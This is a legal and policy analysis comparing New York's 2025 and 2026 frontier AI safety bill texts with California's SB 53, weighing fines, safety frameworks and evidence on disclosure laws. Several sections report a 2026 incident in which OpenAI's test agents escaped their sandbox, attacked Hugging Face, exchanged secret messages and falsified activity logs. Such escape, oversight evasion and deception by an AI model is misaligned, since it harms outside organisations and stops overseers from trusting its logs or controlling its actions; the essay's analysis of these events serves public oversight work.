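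OpenAI handled its two thresholds differently. In the model's system card, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cyber risk, yet treated the model as if it had. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. Each choice may have been reasonable, but together they show that when nobody can measure a threshold well, much depends on who decides whether it has been crossed.

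The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the allegation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

S8828 would not fully settle the same dispute in New York. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state, but they tend to read an unclear penalty law in the defendant's favor, which would favor the company. Because a framework is neither a contract nor a statute, a judge could draw on either rule. The act excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading could still be a violation, though the court would set the fine according to the violation's severity.

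A company could also run into trouble by clarifying its framework in a safety report. If the clarification changed what the framework required, the company would have to publish the modified framework with a justification. Otherwise, the company would have been bound by the clarified meaning all along.

### Why California's larger case rests on other laws

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different event. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that on 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

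The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a case about misleading safety claims and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, not about a failure to follow a safety framework. It reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

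In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The remedies may explain the state's choice of laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the general laws, the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's highest court counted violations by the number of people who had heard a seller's false claims. Under that approach,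 a misleading safety claim to one million users could lead to $2.5 billion in penalties.

Private groups are using the same law. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organizations, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. New York's act gives private groups no right to sue when a developer breaks its own framework.

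### The fines against revenue

The maximum fines matter less as a company's revenue grows. The table shows each text's maximum fines as a share of one year's revenue at $500 million, which is the 2026 text's threshold, and at two illustrative levels, $5 billion and $20 billion.

| Yearly revenue | 2025 text, first violation ($10 million) | 2025 text, later violation ($30 million) | 2026 text, first violation ($1 million) | 2026 text, later violation ($3 million) |
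|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.005% | 0.015% |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation, in about 26 minutes, and $3 million, the maximum for a later one, in about 80. Fines for separate violations would add up. If the company skipped a promised test, skipped the committee review and then misdescribed both in its transparency report, a court might impose fines of $1 million, $3 million and $3 million. The $7 million total is about three hours' revenue.

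Changing the framework costs almost nothing, so even a small fine is more expensive. A company that wants to drop a safeguard and is willing to say so therefore has no reason to break the law. Fines matter mainly for a company that wants to keep the reputation its promise brings without doing the work it promised.

### A costly oversight method under the two texts

Suppose a developer finds that its new model has crossed the threshold it set for dangerous hacking ability. In tests, the model sometimes breaks into computers it was not told to touch, and sometimes hides this from the software that monitors it. The company can build an oversight system in which a second model checks every sensitive action and trained staff approve the riskiest ones. This would take four months and postpone about $400 million in sales. Or it can release the model now with its existing monitor, which misses more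 of this behavior.

Under the 2025 text, the company could not release the model with the existing monitor if doing so would leave an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The hacking would count, because the model does it with no meaningful human intervention and it would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose the existing monitor leaves a 5 percent chance of an incident that does $10 billion in damage, and the better system cuts that chance to 0.5 percent. The expected loss falls from $500 million to $50 million. A court that compared this $450 million saving with the system's $400 million cost would probably find that skipping the system left an unreasonable risk. The company would then have broken both the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

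If the chances were 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the saving would be only $90 million, and skipping might be lawful. The bill did not specify whether a court should count the company's lost sales. The company could also have chosen a cheaper remedy, such as selling the model only to customers who used it in isolated systems, if that made the remaining risk reasonable.

Under the 2026 text, a company's duty to use a safeguard depends on its framework, not on the size of the risk. If the company has committed to having the two-stage oversight system in place before it releases a model over the threshold, skipping the system is unlawful even if the risk is tiny. If the framework leaves the choice of suitable mitigations to a committee, the committee can choose the existing monitor even if the risk is enormous. A company that promised the system can also remove the promise, publish its reason and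 release the model.

| Situation | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping leaves an unreasonable risk; the plan promised the method | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Skipping leaves an unreasonable risk; the plan did not promise it | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Skipping leaves an unreasonable risk; the company first removed the promise from its plan | Unlawful | Lawful if it publishes the change and its reason |
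| Remaining risk is reasonable; the plan promised the method | Unlawful, because the company did not implement its protocol | Unlawful |
| Remaining risk is reasonable; the plan did not promise it | Lawful | Lawful |

The fourth row reflects the duty to implement the protocol, as it appears in the New York State Senate's print of the 2025 text. The amendment kept a similar duty but removed the ban on unreasonably risky models.

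The comparison changes if the company skips the oversight system while still testing the model. The 2025 text's safeguards and ban did not apply to testing, so a break-in at that stage, like the attack on Hugging Face, would at most have triggered the reporting duty. Under the 2026 text, if a company promised in its framework to isolate and monitor its agents during tests and then failed to do so, the attorney general could sue, provided a court accepted that testing counts as internal use.

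### What this means for expensive safety methods

The 2026 text holds companies to the safety methods they have already promised but does much less to make them promise new ones. This matters most for methods that are costly and unproven, such as having people approve an AI agent's riskier actions, inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of deception, and retraining a model that has learned to hide its behavior. A company unsure whether such a method will work, or how long it will take, has good reason to call it a goal rather than a promise, as Anthropic's policy does with its monitoring plans.

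Competition strengthens the reason to promise little. If one developer promises four months of oversight work and its rival promises only to consider the options, the first can lawfully match the rival's release date only by publicly dropping its promise, a step the rival doesn't have to take. Under the 2025 text, both would have faced the same test of remaining risk, so the careful company would have had less to lose by promising more.

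Defenders of the 2026 text reply that publication makes it harder for a company to back away from its plan, even when the law allows it. The two disputes of February 2026 give this reply some support. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because it could compare a published framework with a published safety report. Anthropic's change drew immediate criticism, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments".

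Anthropic has since changed the policy several times and recorded its reasons. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a substantive addition, though it is uncertain whether criticism prompted it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still lists an appendix that makes some commitments depend on competitors.

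Publicity can also make it easier for developers to weaken their frameworks. Many companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. S8828 will require every developer that weakens its framework to publish a reason, which competitors can then repeat. Williams and Freund still viewed Anthropic's change fairly positively, because they thought openly weakening the framework was better than making a promise the company would not keep. That argument is a sound defense of one company's candor but a less reassuring basis for a state's safety rules, because the public remains exposed to whatever risk the promise was meant to reduce.

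The pressure is also weakest where outsiders can see least. A customer may notice that a chatbot has started answering questions about pathogens, and a watchdog can compare two public documents, but neither can easily tell whether a company still has people reviewing what its AI agents do inside its own network. The quarterly summaries that companies send to New York do not have to include what the reviewers missed.

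## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

The 2026 text relies largely on publicity to control risks that the 2025 text would have limited by law. A developer that must publish its safety plan may write a better one, or follow it more closely, because customers, competitors and officials can read it. California has required developers to publish their plans since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its law is similar enough to New York's for the results to matter in both states.

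### California's first year

There is little evidence on whether developers meet even the duty that is easiest to check, publishing a framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic had published a framework for the law before it took effect, so her statement goes too far if she meant publication. It is fair if she meant following the framework, because nobody outside the companies has to check that. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly says the bill makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without setting standards for the explanation.

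Most of the frameworks also cannot be credited to the law. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, after governments and AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. SB 53 made an existing practice compulsory. If it has changed anything, the change should appear in what the frameworks promise or in how often companies keep to them.

Under California's law, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies failed to report. Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for a report when the law passed, so legislators may never have expected many reports.

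California's attorney general has not publicly used SB 53's penalties. A watchdog's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no announced action under the law, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI cites other statutes on its cover. Developers may be keeping their promises, the promises may be too loose to break, or the attorney general's office may lack the information to tell.

SB 53's more careful supporters expect less from it at this stage. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, the report still listed basic choices for California to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concluded that the state needs to make sure companies report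 enough about serious incidents. One co-author now works at Cal OES, which receives the reports, and another at Anthropic, which has to file them, so neither is likely to be hostile to the law.

### What the grades measure

Several groups of researchers have graded AI companies on their safety documents. The study closest to this question is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or named a capability level at which it would pause development.

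The researchers also calculated that a framework combining the best practices already in use across the twelve would score 52 percent. The highest-scoring company could have gained at least 17 points by copying its competitors, and the lowest-scoring 44. Defenders of disclosure expect publication to spread good practice, but by the end of 2025 it had not done so. Most of the frameworks were less than two years old, though, so companies had not had long to learn from one another.

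These grades date from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, so they are only a baseline for measuring the law's effect. Repeating the grading a year later would be an easy test, but the European Union has also been asking the same companies for safety frameworks, so either the EU or SB 53 could be responsible for any improvement. The low scores do show what the American laws permit, since a company scoring 8 percent might comply with SB 53 as fully as one scoring 35 percent. New York's requirement of detail might rule out the worst frameworks.

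*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only public evidence to score 16 companies on eight commitments they had made under President Biden. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the scores reflect what companies disclose and may understate what they do.

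A developer's public record may also overstate how well it controls its models. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and in 2026 its agents escaped from its test environments and attacked another company. One case cannot discredit a scoring system, but it is a reason not to treat a good public record as proof of control.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, supports one part of the case for New York's law, that disclosure should be compulsory. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, while disclosure was voluntary almost everywhere. Some of the fall came from new criteria and newly graded companies, but companies that had been open did not reliably stay open.

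Compulsory disclosure has not stopped companies from cutting back their safety commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 was in force when at least some of these changes were made, and it allowed them. Nobody knows whether the companies would have cut back further without it.

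### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a goal on their own, in a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

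Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in its reconstruction, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and no one was hurt.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research published an outside investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of the findings. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to work out how the test was scored, while early accounts had described them as trying to steal the answers.

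No AI law prompted Hugging Face or OpenAI to disclose the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI published its account on 21 July.

OpenAI then voluntarily let METR and Redwood investigate, but it set the terms. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded, which are the first things a regulator would ask about. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed.

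California's complaint suggests that voluntary disclosure can be selective. By the time the state sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. Many of these incidents may have been minor, since losing control of an agent does not mean that it attacked anyone.

The California Department of Justice also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behavior and would keep working with the attorney general (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has weighed these claims yet. Pennsylvania's attorney general had earlier joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from the company (Pennsylvania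 Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### Whether New York would have heard of it

Neither New York text was in force in July 2026. The table applies both definitions to the facts now public.

| Requirement | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 text: an event on its list | The agents went beyond their instructions, and the controls on them failed | Met |
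| 2025 text: evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Agents broke into another company without human direction, but did little damage | Probably met |
| 2026 text: death or bodily injury, after a theft of weights or a loss of control | Nobody was hurt | Not met |
| 2026 text: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Damage was far below $1 billion | Not met |
| 2026 text: deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents falsified logs and hid messages | Probably met |
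| 2026 text: outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior | The test measured hacking skill | Probably met, but open to dispute |
| 2026 text: a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, but did little damage | Unclear |

The better view is that an autonomous attack on a real company is good evidence of risk, which was the standard in the 2025 text, because damage from a model's own hacking counted toward critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in with so little damage is weak evidence about harm on the scale of $1 billion. The duty to report, unlike the ban, also covered models being tested.

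A report within 72 hours would have added little to what OpenAI announced on 21 July. The 2025 text would have mattered more in May and June. If the irregular activity OpenAI had detected by then was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, the company would have had to tell the state weeks before the attack. But the 72-hour period started only once the company knew enough to form a reasonable belief, so signs that its staff overlooked would not have started it. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the unreleased model involved had enough connection to New York for the act to cover it, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on public sale.

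The 2026 definition is much harder to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply it to the break-in in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The break-in caused no injuries and little damage, so only the category on deception could apply, and they conclude that it is unclear whether the break-in meets all of that category's conditions. Their analysis also covers Illinois, which uses the same definition.

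They were cautious about deception because public reports in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR reported falsified logs, which make the element of deception much easier to prove. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were misleading a scoring system rather than the company, but false logs would deceive anyone at the company who relied on them.

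Two news accounts overstate the exclusion for evaluations. KQED writes that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The law's text excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on assigned tasks, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena read the clause the same way and think the condition is arguably met. A company could answer that a hacking test invites a model to get around controls, so hiding its tracks is part of what the test elicits. If courts accepted that, a developer could keep many incidents out of the definition by describing its tests broadly.

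The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think the incident fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar losses in the definition, because its cost was limited. A reasonable counterargument is that similar behavior by 700 agents inside a hospital network or a payment system might well cause such losses, and that until July nobody had shown that agents would cooperate in an attack of that kind without being told to.

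California's officials have taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, 16 days before METR and Redwood published the evidence about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow may have been right on the law, but his timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection. To decide whether a report is due, a company or an official must already know whether an agent deceived its developer and whether the risk has grown, which are the facts a report is supposed to reveal.

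New York's DIGIT will apply the same words from January 2027, but it does not have to follow California's reading. It can accept a broader one, though a company that disagreed could challenge it in court. The act's "short and plain statement" would leave out most of what Arnold and Llerena think officials would want to know, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the company took to notice and whether similar things had happened before. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask for some of this.

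### Restraint without a rule

OpenAI's next actions are better evidence for defenders of disclosure. In July it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August it paused some internal work on its next flagship, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported on 18 August that the company had also stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and OpenAI later said it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

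On 20 September an agent got out again, during a training run, and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

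A company gave up revenue and time, though no AI law in New York or California required it to and no release ban was in force. These decisions are not enough to determine what a ban would have added, or to conclude that one is unnecessary.

Suppose a developer finishes ten models, two of which create an unreasonable risk, and it shelves one of the two and releases the other. A ban would have been redundant for the shelved model but might have stopped the release. The public learns about the shelved model from the news, but without the company's test results, it can't distinguish the risky release from the others. The known cases of restraint are therefore the ones where a ban matters least.

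The ban might not have covered the shelved model, either. A model that strays from its authorized limits might open the wrong file or attack another company, and only the second would bear much on critical harm. Most of the pauses concerned training and testing, which the 2025 text left out of its ban. Only the canceled release, and perhaps some of the pauses in tool use by OpenAI's own staff, were the kind of decision the ban governed.

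The circumstances were also unusual. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI, members of Congress were demanding its records and the industry was watching its next release, so the company had strong reasons to be careful whatever the law said. OpenAI also chose when to resume, whereas under the ban New York's attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

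Publicity probably did affect these decisions. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and promising to invest "significantly more" in stopping misaligned behavior quickly. But the publicity began with the victim, California's disclosure law had no part in it, and it came after the harm. Learning of a danger that late is tolerable when a few datasets were opened, but it would be a poor way to learn about a pathogen.

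OpenAI has since asked for a rule on conduct as well as disclosure. In August it proposed amending SB 53 to require companies to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* treats this as a reversal, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed. OpenAI had already promised more monitoring, so the rule would require little more of OpenAI while binding rivals that had made no such promise. The proposal is partly self-interested, but it also suggests that OpenAI, after its own failure, did not expect voluntary measures to be enough across the industry.

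On 4 September the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, verified by third parties (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) carries the statement). They said the pact would not replace government action but that AI was moving faster than governments could. Their request suggests they did not think their own disclosure laws were already slowing developers down.

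### What planning and disclosure laws have done elsewhere

Studies of older laws are better designed, because those laws applied to thousands of firms and researchers could compare covered firms with uncovered ones. The closest match to New York's framework requirement is a set of laws in 14 states that, from the late 1980s, required factories using toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing pollution. Factories chose their own methods, and most of the laws did not require them to carry out the plans.

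*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring pollution-prevention plans. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more, by about 30 percent, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The difference faded after about six years. This is the best evidence for the 2026 text, since it shows that a duty to plan can change conduct even when the law sets no standard for the plan. It also suggests that the benefit is greatest at the start, when managers look closely at a problem for the first time.

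Those factories differed from AI developers in two ways. Wasted chemicals cost money, so a manager who had to study the waste could find changes that paid for themselves. Some AI safety work also pays, because customers dislike unreliable models, but months of extra oversight before a release mostly cost money. The factories also had to report to a public federal database how many pounds of each chemical they released, so neighbors, officials and Bennear could tell whether the plans worked. No comparable figure exists for the risk that a model helps cause a catastrophe.

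Restaurant hygiene grades, the best-known example of disclosure, may have raised inspection scores without making diners safer. From 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants post a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, customers favored cleaner restaurants and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rebuilt the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and disputed the health result. They traced the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak that had struck southern California before the grades began. Similarly, better safety documents from AI companies may not show that a disclosure law has made their models safer.

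Even if the original findings hold, the comparison with AI is weak. The restaurant grades differed from AI developers' disclosures in two ways. A county inspector assigned the grades on one scale, and the diners who read them were the people at risk.

Drinking water is a better comparison on that last point, because households can seldom change their supplier. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a federal rule that made larger water suppliers mail customers an annual report on water quality. In Massachusetts, suppliers that had to mail the reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Disclosure can therefore work even when customers cannot leave, perhaps because suppliers fear complaints and politicians. But the reports told customers how often the supplier had broken existing legal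 limits on contaminants, and publicity made suppliers take those limits more seriously. If the same is true of AI developers, disclosure would have worked best alongside the release ban that New York repealed.

Disclosure can also make conduct worse. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. AI developers can be selective too, by choosing which tests they run. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report on any risk assessment they make, without setting a minimum standard, gives them a reason to make fewer or weaker ones. New York's quarterly summaries of internal risk create this incentive.

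These studies suggest several conditions under which disclosure or planning improves conduct. New York's law meets few of them.

| Condition | Where it held | Frontier AI under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| The public can see whether results improve | Pounds of chemicals released; violations of water limits | Catastrophes are too rare to count, and the act requires reports of few near misses |
| Someone independent does the grading | Restaurant inspections | Developers assess themselves; a university center will test released models |
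| Readers can act on what they learn | Diners; water customers and their politicians | Officials and voters can; most potential victims are not customers |
| A legal limit stands behind the disclosure | Drinking water | No limit on the remaining risk |
| Precautions can pay for themselves | Less chemical waste | Sometimes, but long delays before release rarely do |

New York could do better on the first two without reviving the ban, by requiring independent assessments and reports of near misses. The fourth would need a new law on developers' conduct.

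Researchers will also struggle to measure the effect of New York's law once it is in force. Bennear could compare factories in states with different rules, but the few companies that train frontier models sell in every state, so nearly all of them will have to obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. New York's disclosure duties and Illinois's audits begin on the same day, so if frameworks become more specific in 2027, it will be hard to tell which law caused the change.
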